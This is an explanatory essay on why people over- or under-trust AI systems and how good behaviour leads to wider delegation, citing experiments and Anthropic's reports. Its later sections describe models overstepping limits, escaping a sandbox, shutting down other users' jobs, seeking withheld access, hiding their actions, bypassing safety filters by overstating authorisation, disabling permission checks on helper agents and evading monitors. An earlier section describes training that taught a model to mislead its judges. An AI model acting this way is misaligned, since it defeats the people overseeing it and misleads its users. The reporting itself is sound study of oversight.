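Dell'Acqua drew on the model by Athey's group in which a better AI can leave a firm worse off. In Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an organisation wants to find a good project. The AI finds the organisation's favourite with probability E. If it fails, the organisation falls back on an employee, who finds a project with a probability that depends on effort. That project is worth only α as much to the organisation, because the employee chooses the one that suits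 the employee best. Effort pays off for the employee only when the AI comes up empty, so the employee puts in less of it as E rises. When the AI has the final say, the simplest version of the model gives

expected value = E + α × (1 − E)²

With α = 0.8, the organisation gets 0.80 without an AI and 0.69 with one that succeeds 37.5% of the time. It does better with an AI only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which an organisation deliberately biases against the employee's preferences so that the employee works hard to keep the AI's choices from being adopted.

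Both models assume a very capable person. In the recruiter model, anyone who reads an application judges it correctly, and in the simplest version of the other model, an employee with no AI always finds a project. Real recruiters without AI were right 72% of the time, less often than the worse AI. If the employee's reward for success is halved, an employee with no AI succeeds half the time, and the expected value becomes E + 0.4 × (1 − E)², which rises with every improvement in the AI. So these arguments for a deliberately weaker AI apply best to jobs that attentive people do much better than the AI, and there are fewer of those jobs each year.

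Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for the predicted dip in people's accuracy in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In an online experiment, people judged whether statements were true, given an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The researchers measured V(x), the share of statements with AI estimate x that people classified correctly. In Dell'Acqua's model with C = 0.2, V is 100% for estimates between 20% and 80%, then falls suddenly to 80% when the AI becomes confident enough for the person to stop reading. A better AI gives fewer estimates in the middle and more near 0 and 100%, so a drop like this could make a better AI harmful.

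Agarwal and colleagues estimated a convex (bowl-shaped) accuracy curve, with no such drop. The average of a bowl-shaped curve rises when its inputs spread out, so as long as the curve itself stays the same, a more informative AI cannot lower people's average accuracy. People made less effort when the AI was confident, but this lowered their accuracy much less than the better information raised it. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this result with those of Dell'Acqua and of Athey's group.

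### Overriding a machine that is right

In the fact-checking experiment, people shown a confident AI estimate would have done better to accept it. The recruiters would have too, since they were right 74% of the time with the 85% accurate AI and 85% of the time with the nearly perfect one. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like the recruiters'.

Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues addressed this pattern in a 2025 IEEE journal paper, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on that work for general readers. It cites one study in which experienced radiologists were about 60% accurate in diagnosing a lung cancer from scans and an AI was 80% accurate, and reports that radiologists working with AI tend to do worse than the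 AI would alone. Studies of baggage screening, face matching and spotting fake reviews have found the same. The article's explanation is that people often interfere too much with a very reliable system because they feel they must contribute something, underestimate how good the AI is and trust human judgement more.

A little arithmetic shows why interference gets harder to justify as AI improves. Let A be the AI's accuracy, h the share of its mistakes that a person overrides, and f the share of its correct answers that the person overrides by mistake. In a yes-or-no task,

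accuracy together = A × (1 − f) + (1 − A) × h

Overriding an AI helps only when a person overrides more mistakes than correct answers. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the person must be more than 5.7 times as likely to override a mistake as a correct answer. At 99% accuracy, the person must be more than 99 times as likely.

By a rough estimate from the recruiters' results, those with the 85% AI overrode 52% of its mistakes and 22% of its correct answers. Needless overrides spoiled about 18 decisions in every hundred, and missed AI mistakes spoiled about 7. Those with the 75% AI overrode about 95% of its mistakes and 31% of its correct answers, so they fixed about as many decisions as they spoiled. Complacency may explain why recruiters caught fewer of the better AI's mistakes, but the two systems made different mistakes. Recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time overall, so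 the mistakes they caught 95% of the time may have been easier to spot.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who take over when a system fails, people who detect its errors, and people who do better together with the AI than either would alone. This distinction changes how the older experiments bear on the main question. The flight simulator experiment measured whether people detected errors. The recruiter study scored every decision, so a needless override counted as much as a missed mistake. That is fair when the two do about equal harm, as in choosing whom to interview. But a person who stops an AI agent ten times needlessly and once when it is about to delete a company's records has done well. When failures are rare and very harmful, the share of mistakes that people catch matters more than their overall accuracy.

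### After people see a mistake

People sometimes abandon a machine after seeing it fail. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. In some of their experiments, people predicted how well applicants would do in business school, then chose whether to stake their pay on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it make forecasts, including wrong ones, chose it less often than people who had not. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

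Trust also depends on the kind of mistake a system makes. In 2006 Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson had people search for targets with an automated aid. When the aid failed on easy searches, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the hard ones, where they needed it most, and they did worse overall than people whose aid failed only on hard searches. People seem to assume that a machine that gets easy cases wrong can't be trusted with difficult ones. That is often a good guess about a human colleague but a poor one about a language model, which may get 3 + 5 wrong and still write a working program.

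An openly erratic system keeps its users careful, but if its faults are embarrassing enough, many people will stop using it, even for work it does better than they do. This prevents accidents, but they lose the benefit of the system. Similarly, people who hear too many false alarms start ignoring the alarm or switch it off.

The evidence is fairly clear that people underuse good advice from language models, but the cause may be different. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes of underuse, including past errors, discomfort with automation and people's overestimates of their own ability. In the fact-checking experiment, which used GPT-4o, Agarwal and colleagues found that overconfidence explained almost all of the underuse. People gave about the right weight to the AI's estimates and too much to their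 own judgement. In earlier work, Agarwal and others had attributed underuse to too little confidence in the AI. Neither result repeats Dietvorst's experiment. The fact-checking study varied what people learned of the AI's estimates, not how often they had seen it fail.

### Coding agents and other language models

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants used a coding agent to write Python functions, and researchers planted defects in some of the agent's code. *Blatant defects* failed the automatic checks that participants could run before accepting the code, while *silent defects* passed them even though the code was just as wrong. An agent that produced only silent defects would have a clean record, like the systems in the Cold Takes story.

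Experienced programmers may be especially prone to checking an AI system's work less closely once it has a good track record. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which they supervised coding agents and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests and that the agent would follow its plan. These shortcuts save a lot of time and work well as long as tests catch most faults, but they miss defects that the tests don't detect.

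People also extend trust earned on one kind of task to other kinds. A pilot's experience with an autopilot concerns the one job it does, but someone who has had fifty good summaries from a chatbot may then rely on it for tax law, though the summaries are little evidence that it will get tax law right. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the versatility of language models can create an "illusion of universal competence" that hides weaknesses in particular fields.

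Mitchell and colleagues suggest that complacent supervision could make the systems themselves worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on whether people approve of what they do. Approval from a tired supervisor who accepts everything that reads smoothly looks the same as approval from an alert one who has checked the work. If developers treat both as success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. They present this as a potential feedback loop and have no measurements of it. One of their remedies is to insert known errors into an agent's work to see whether the supervisor notices, much like the planted errors that Yin and colleagues proposed as a basis for pay.

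One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often several steps into a plan that is still running. They also think the systems are changing too fast for habits to settle. The experiments were too short to show whether people adapt, since the flight simulator sessions added up to two hours and the recruiters worked for about one.

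Records of real accidents cover a longer period but are much cruder. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 reported AI incidents from 2015 to 2025 by whether people had relied on a system without adequate checks. The number of such incidents rose as AI spread, but their share of all incidents stayed about the same. One might expect the share to climb if better systems were making people steadily more careless. However, news reports are a poor sample of what goes wrong, and errors that nobody notices never get into the database.

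The recruiter study comes closest to showing that a more accurate AI can lead to worse results overall, but its one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance. The fact-checking study, the one experiment here that measured total accuracy with a language model, points the other way. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in their task, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. That estimate assumes that people would respond to a confident answer from the newer model as they did to one from GPT-4o, which might not be true after they had seen the newer model proved right for a few months.

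## How a fluent and friendly manner wins trust

Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and the people in the flight simulator had two hours to find out. Someone opening a chatbot for the first time knows nothing about its record but still tends to decide within a few sentences whether to believe it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe trust in AI as something people infer. People who don't know a system's record have little to base that inference on except how it writes.

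### Why the cues mislead

Judging other people by their manner works quite well. Someone who explains a tax rule in clear, orderly sentences has usually understood it, because it is hard to write clearly about something one doesn't understand. A language model is trained above all to produce well-formed text, and its sentences are just as clear when the rule is invented. Vidotto (2026) argues in a self-published essay, *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, that readers can feel deceived although nobody meant to deceive them, because training aims at plausible text and then rewards helpful, persuasive replies.

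A quick answer from a colleague suggests that she already knew it. A chatbot's speed depends mostly on the length of the answer and how busy the company's computers are, although models that reason before replying tend to take longer over hard questions. A colleague who sounds certain is risking her reputation, so most people learn to say "I think" when they are guessing, but a chatbot loses nothing within the conversation by sounding sure. Friendliness in a person often means some concern for the listener, or at least a relationship worth protecting, but developers can train a model to be friendly, as Maiya and colleagues did with their *loving* persona.

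People have normally read the sources they cite. In February 2025 researchers asked several chatbots 250 health questions, and HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* reports that no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. The typical list was 40% complete. Many newer chatbots search the web before answering, so their links are more likely to exist, but the pages may be poor sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims from topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more non-credible ones on sensitive topics.

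The value of a cue depends on how much more often it comes with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose a colleague is right 80% of the time, and sounds sure in 90% of her right answers and 30% of her wrong ones. When she sounds sure, the odds that she is right triple from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 92%. If a chatbot is also right 80% of the time but sounds sure every time, its tone carries no information, and the chance that it is right stays at 80%. A user who interprets its tone as they would the colleague's will put its error rate at about 8% when it is really 20%, and so may skip checks worth making.

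The chatbots in the health test came close to this imaginary one. Two experts judged 49.6% of their answers problematic. Yet the chatbots were consistently confident and declined to answer only two of 250 prompts, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*. The models are now nearly two years old, and the questions came from subjects where misinformation is common, so the error rate is weak evidence of how often today's chatbots err in ordinary use.

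### Ginger and chemotherapy

In a 2026 experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, people rated a fluent chatbot that made things up about as credible as a curt but accurate one. This is less surprising if they had no way of knowing which facts were wrong, but people who ask a chatbot for help are usually in the same position.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got back a false answer. Some answers were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some people used a conversational version and others a flat one. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* describes how the conversational version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while the flat one gave instant,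 impersonal answers. People found the same kind of false information more credible when it came from the conversational version.

Liao and Sundar explain this with the *negative machine heuristic*, the common assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements. A chatty manner makes people less likely to think of this assumption. On this account, the friendly chatbot only had to stop seeming like a machine to win trust, even if it did not seem especially expert.

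The experiment also varied whether people could check the answer. One group had no way to do so, one saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had to click a verification button before going on, and one could choose whether to click it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State news article, reports that trust fell only among people who clicked the button. About half of those who had a choice clicked it.

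People who chose to click may have had more doubts to begin with, so the results from the group that had to click are better evidence that checking itself lowered trust. Every answer was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and the experiment can't show whether checking made people better at telling true answers from false ones or just more suspicious. It also can't separate the effects of small talk, gradual typing and a good memory, since the conversational version had all three.

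### Confidence that people read into a machine

People place some trust in a machine before it has written anything. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven small experiments, most of them on people watching another party make decisions. In the basic task, the other party looked at two patches of visual noise and picked the one that contained a faint striped pattern. The participant then guessed, on a scale from 0 to 100, how confident that party had been. Half the time participants believed they were watching a person and half the time a robot or a computer algorithm, but the same process generated the accuracy and response times of both.

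| Task, and how the machine appeared | People | Confidence seen in machine | Confidence seen in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern; robot with human-like behaviour | 113 | 54 | 46 |
| Faint pattern; robot, with faster and steadier behaviour | 109 | 64 | 52 |
| Faint pattern; "computer algorithm", no picture | 56 | 57 | 48 |
| Which country has more or fewer people; algorithm | 59 | 63 | 59 |
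| Which emotion a face shows; algorithm | 60 | 70 | 70 |

On questions with a right answer, people thought the machine was more confident even though it behaved no differently. In the first experiment, they also rated it as more trustworthy, by a third of a standard deviation, and more competent, by 0.7 standard deviations. Faster answers seemed more confident, whoever gave them.

People may rate a machine highly without relying on it, so in a further experiment with 52 people, Colombatto and Fleming let participants make a choice, see advice from the person or the algorithm, and then change their minds. When the advice disagreed with them, participants switched about 30% of the time. The odds of switching were roughly four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm as when it came from the person, although the advice was equally good in both cases.

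The gap was widest at the start and narrowed as people watched the machine make mistakes, though it did not disappear. Beliefs about past accuracy also mattered. In the last experiment, people first watched one algorithm score 79% and another 54%, and then saw both perform equally well, at about 65%. They still judged the one that had done better earlier to be about four points more confident. A good record therefore makes each new answer look more certain than it is, in addition to making people check less.

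The participants were mostly men, all recruited online, and none of them dealt with a chatbot. It's reasonable to expect software to be good at spotting faint patterns, so some of the gap may come from a sensible guess that was wrong in this experiment. The machine had no advantage in the emotion task, which supports this explanation. People seem to credit machines with precision but doubt their judgement, and if Liao and Sundar are right, a conversational manner weakens that doubt. People might then credit a friendly chatbot with both precision and judgement, though neither team tested this.

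One remedy would be for systems to state how sure they are. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave people advice from an AI with stated levels of confidence, and found that when the AI understated its confidence, people rejected correct advice. Participants also considered the AI more useful when it was highly confident. Confidence that matched its accuracy made it seem more useful too, so a company selling a chatbot has some incentive to make it honest about its confidence, but also an incentive to make it sound certain.

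An AI's certainty may also make its users more certain. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people who had AI help in a 2026 experiment got 9% of their answers right, compared with 27% for people working alone. Only 3% of those with AI help were willing to admit that they didn't know, compared with 44% of those without it. Paying for correct answers raised the AI group's figures to 16% and 8%. With accuracy that low, the AI's advice must have been wrong on most of these questions, so the experiment shows how people behave when the AI fails, not how often it fails.

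### Training that makes errors more convincing

Users could learn to discount a style that makes every answer more believable, but that is harder if training makes wrong answers in particular more convincing. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested for this effect using the standard method of training on human ratings. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, in one task about long reading passages and another about computer programs. After training, the model was no better at either task, but it was better at convincing the judges. The share of wrong answers they accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to pick or invent evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests. Nobody had asked it to mislead anyone, but raters rewarded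 answers that looked right to them, and training reinforced whatever earned those ratings.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared older and newer models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT series. They reported that early models often avoided questions they could not answer. An evasive reply at least lets the user know to look elsewhere. The larger models with more training on human feedback tended to give sensible-looking wrong answers instead, and people checking the answers frequently overlooked the mistakes.

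Both results are about models that companies have since replaced, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that on a test of obscure facts, a small GPT-5 model declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, so a ranking by correct answers alone would have put it slightly ahead. The newer model was much more honest about what it didn't know, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

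Other mistakes are harder to train away because they make a text read better. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee collected almost 5,000 summaries of scientific papers from ten leading models, and Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that up to 73% contained inaccurate conclusions. A typical exaggeration turns "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective", and most readers would prefer the second sentence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has complained more broadly that the apparent quality of recent systems' work is improving faster than its actual quality.

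Warmth can make a model less accurate. A team at the University of Oxford tuned several models, among them GPT-4o and one of Meta's Llama models, to reply more warmly. GeekWeek's *Miłe chatboty częściej się mylą i sieją dezinformację. Naukowcy ostrzegają*, a Polish news report on the work, states that the warmer versions made 10 to 30% more errors and were 40% more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, especially when the user seemed sad or stressed. Asked about the story that Hitler escaped to Argentina, a warm version mentioned that some people believe it and referred to supposed documents, while the original model answered that he died in 1945. Warmth doesn't always have this effect, since only one of Maiya and colleagues' three models clearly became less truthful under a kindly persona. But together with Liao and Sundar's result, the Oxford findings mean that making a system warmer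 can make it wrong more often and its mistakes easier to believe.

### Hidden and open persuasion

A misaligned system might use the trust it has won to change people's minds as well as to pass on errors. Chatbots are very persuasive when they argue openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people ranging from ordinary volunteers to professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their subject, researched it beforehand and competed for bonuses of £1,000. It also raised nearly three times as much real money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm.

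Its advantage came largely from producing more information, faster. After coaching, the experts did as well as an AI that the researchers had limited to human speed and message length. Earlier experiments with voters also suggest that information persuades people. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that the chatbots' most common tactic was "being polite and providing evidence", and that bots told to avoid facts persuaded far fewer people. The evidence was not always true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a large British study from 2025, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

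People in such experiments can see the arguments and answer them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for influence that gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and "manipulation" for influence that works by deceiving them. The fear about sane-seeming systems is mostly about manipulation, with a pleasant assistant nudging its user for months without the user noticing.

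Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this fear by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

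The open conversation's effect would probably fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the same share lasted here, the 21 points would shrink to 8 or 9, still far more than eight weeks of hidden argument achieved.

The weak result for covert persuasion is surprising, because people resist when they know that someone wants to change their mind. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy questions in which the chatbot was less persuasive when participants saw its persuasive instructions before the chat. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a little instruction beforehand. The same arguments ought therefore to work better when the persuader's intent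 is hidden. The most likely explanation for the weak result is that a covert persuader gets to say very little, because it must wait for the subject to come up and can't press the point without giving itself away. The open chatbot could spend a whole conversation on the policy, with all the information that Hackenburg and colleagues found so effective.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, while ordinary informative conversations with the same models had no detectable effect. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade*, describes AI-written comments that beat human ones at changing minds on a Reddit debating forum. The comments argued openly, but readers did not know that a machine had written them.

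Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the results from studies have not shown up in real politics, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have had the technology available. This is a real setback for the argument that sane-seeming systems are more dangerous, because it suggests that long, friendly acquaintance with a chatbot does not by itself leave people open to whatever it slips into the conversation.

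If the experiment's three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly a thousand people, which makes it difficult to distinguish a shift of 0.034 standard deviations from no shift. If the one-point shift is real, it could matter when millions of people use the same assistant, since moving one voter in a hundred from one side to the other changes the margin by two points. A cleverer chatbot might also steer a conversation towards its subject instead of waiting for it to come up.

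More importantly, the participants already had an opinion on the policy, and the chatbot was arguing against it, whereas Liao and Sundar's participants asked a question and wanted an answer. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a contract has no view of clause 14 to defend, and is unlikely to notice if the summary leaves it out. The one-point result measures change in political opinions, not how often people would catch a mistake or a lie in work they had asked the system to do.

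## How good behaviour leads people to hand over more

Trusting a chatbot too much may leave someone with a bad summary of a contract. The risk is greater with an AI agent, because the user may already have given it access to the company's servers, permission to change files and an afternoon to work unsupervised. *Delegation* here means the tasks, permissions and freedom from supervision that people give a system. The clearest documented case of a well-behaved model getting more of all three comes from Anthropic, whose staff used the model for their own work before any customer did.

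### The guide on the harder climb

Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, on 7 April 2026. The company had decided against a general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave it only to partners who would use it to protect software. Of all the models Anthropic had released, this was the best aligned by nearly every measure the company had, but Anthropic believed it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them.

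To explain how both can be true, Anthropic compares two mountaineering guides. The novice is more careless, but the seasoned guide may still put clients in greater danger, because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts. The wider scope can more than cancel out the extra caution. Anthropic names three ways in which greater capability does the same for a model:

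- A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or a badly misunderstood request.
- It often solves a task by a method that an ordinary user would not expect, so a casual look at its work reveals less.
- It can work productively with more independence and wider permissions, so its users have a natural reason to watch it less.

In the earlier formula, harm per task = p × (1 − k × d) × L, the first of these raises the loss L, the second lowers d by making checks less effective, and the third lowers k by making them rarer. Better alignment lowers the failure rate p. Suppose people check half of an older model's work and catch 80% of the failures in that half, so 60% of all failures get through. A newer model fails half as often, but people check only a quarter of its work and catch 60% of the failures in that quarter, so 85% get through. If each failure also does twice the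 damage, harm per task is about 40% higher than before, despite the lower failure rate. If the failure rate had not fallen, harm would be 2.8 times as high as before.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives the short explanation that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. This is true, but it applies equally to a capable model that behaves badly, as does the point about unfamiliar methods. Only the loss of supervision depends on how people respond to the model, so only that part of Anthropic's explanation supports the idea that seeming sane is itself a danger.

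### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a review it had never required before. For 24 hours, it kept the model out of the tools in which Claude acts as an agent, while people from its alignment, security and interpretability teams (interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments. They replayed a week of real staff requests, checked whether the model was underperforming on purpose, and pressed it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, which it refused to do. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

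Staff liked the model, which completed harder tasks more reliably than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. They used it broadly, often with wider permissions and less frequent human interaction than earlier models had. Then it did some alarming things. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to try to break out of a sealed computer and send the researcher a message. It succeeded, and the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email. It also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked for. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite warnings to be careful. It also published internal technical material against a user's wishes and looked for access that staff had deliberately withheld. In a few cases, early versions seemed to hide what they had done.

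Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents like these. Nearly all, including the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model, and the company changed the training several times in response. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no separate goal. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

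None of the worst behaviour had appeared in the 24-hour review. Anthropic later found that the review had not tested the model enough in the long working sessions that worried it most. Only a few people had access, so they used the model for fewer kinds of work than people would later, and the short deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Such a review would catch an openly erratic model within the first hour, but any short test is likely to miss rare faults. If a serious fault shows up in one session out of 100,000, a review of 10,000 sessions has about a one in ten chance of catching it.

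Anthropic's other tests were also misleading. Every assessment that isolated the model's inclinations and decisions rated every version of Mythos Preview as a lower risk than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic still thinks those results were right. The extra risk came from what the model could do and what people had started using it for, which tests of character don't measure. The company admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first started using them.

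The case is limited evidence because Anthropic describes the wider permissions and lighter supervision without figures and gives no comparable count of incidents for Opus 4.6. Its ranking of Mythos Preview as the riskiest model is therefore a judgement, though a company has little obvious reason to exaggerate the risk of its own product. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, puts that risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

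That rating covers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it, contrary to its makers' intentions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, such as by sabotaging safety research. Honest mistakes don't count. Anthropic thinks the likelihood depends partly on supervision. It would consider such harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. The likelihood would be higher if models routinely carried out large technical projects with very little oversight, as a senior engineer does. By April, Mythos Preview had enough access that Anthropic could no longer rule out any of the ways it had listed for this to happen based on limits to the model's access alone.

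### From "very low" to "low"

The rating hardly changed for a few months. Anthropic (2026) kept it at "very low" in the June system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, after correcting a summary that had mistakenly said "low". The card as first published reported that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on alignment and was still sometimes reckless in pursuing users' goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 also gave a rating of "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

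According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models' cyber safeguards were off, as the tests required, and a mistake in an outside company's set-up had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately connected it to the internet.

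Later that month, Anthropic's Risk Report raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", both of which staff were using "heavily" for coding, agent work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The rating was still "low" on 1 September in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic explains there that it raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower one.

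This supports the guide analogy less than it seems to. Anthropic raised the rating because models had done things that its own evaluations missed and outside testers found. Wider delegation was part of the background, but it was not the reason for the change.

The analogy fits the reasoning behind the rating better. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the August argument. Anthropic multiplies the chance that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. For the kinds it already knows about, the chance is high, because it has seen examples. The overall risk is low only because the other two numbers are low, and delegation raises both. Anthropic also argues that customers pose less risk than its own staff because they use the models less, and more cautiously.

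People at Anthropic also do less of the supervising themselves. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that the company adds to its products and systems, according to a news story carried by Webull. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers from the August report that people no longer do most of the code reviews either, since an AI model checks proposed changes. Other models scan logs of the agents' work for sabotage, deception and attempts to avoid being watched, and staff read about 50 of the suspicious cases a week. A second filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also throws out most of the real cases of two kinds of misbehaviour. Thezvi would call the risk "medium", but adds that the report does not strictly define the boundaries between levels.

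Automated monitoring can still catch misbehaviour when people pay less attention. By September it had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very occasionally the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off, which extended its delegated authority beyond what anyone had agreed to. Such events made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and they all served the user's task.

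Monitoring AI systems may also be getting harder, as the analogy predicts. Anthropic tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task on a computer system without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time when it answered without reasoning first and 13.9% of the time when it reasoned. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time either way, against the weaker monitor used in April. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was at undermining the oversight in place then, but it had to upgrade the monitor to keep the two models roughly level.

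### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's staff are unusual users, but the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026, reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026) looked at how customers supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before running a command or changing a file, but users can let it approve its own actions.

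| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. The first row compares people in their first 50 sessions with those who have done about 750, and the second starts from about the tenth session. Automatic approval increased gradually, which Anthropic interprets as a steady build-up of trust. It adds that some users may have been setting up the product to suit them, since it asks about everything by default.

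Growing carelessness alone doesn't explain the rise in interruptions. Experienced users may supervise differently. Those who have turned approvals off can't refuse a bad step beforehand, so they have to notice the trouble and stop the agent. Experienced users may also be better at recognising trouble. But nobody knows how many turns should have been interrupted. If experienced users set harder tasks and more turns go wrong as a result, 9% could be too few.

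The trend may also partly reflect which users stayed. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had done 750 sessions by the time the study came out was an enthusiast, averaging about five a day. People who tried Claude Code, saw it break something and gave up never reach that many sessions.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, people let the agent work unattended for almost twice as long, but only in a small share of turns. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, according to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable.

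This growth was smooth. If people had simply been reacting to better models, one would expect it to jump each time Anthropic released one. The Decoder reports several explanations: experienced users trusting the agent more, more ambitious tasks and steady improvement in the product. Anthropic also describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more independence than people gave them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That is not directly comparable with a 45-minute run, because the model works faster than a person, but it suggests that trust lagged behind ability.

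All this predates Mythos Preview. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic notes that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so many more people have long experience of working with an agent.

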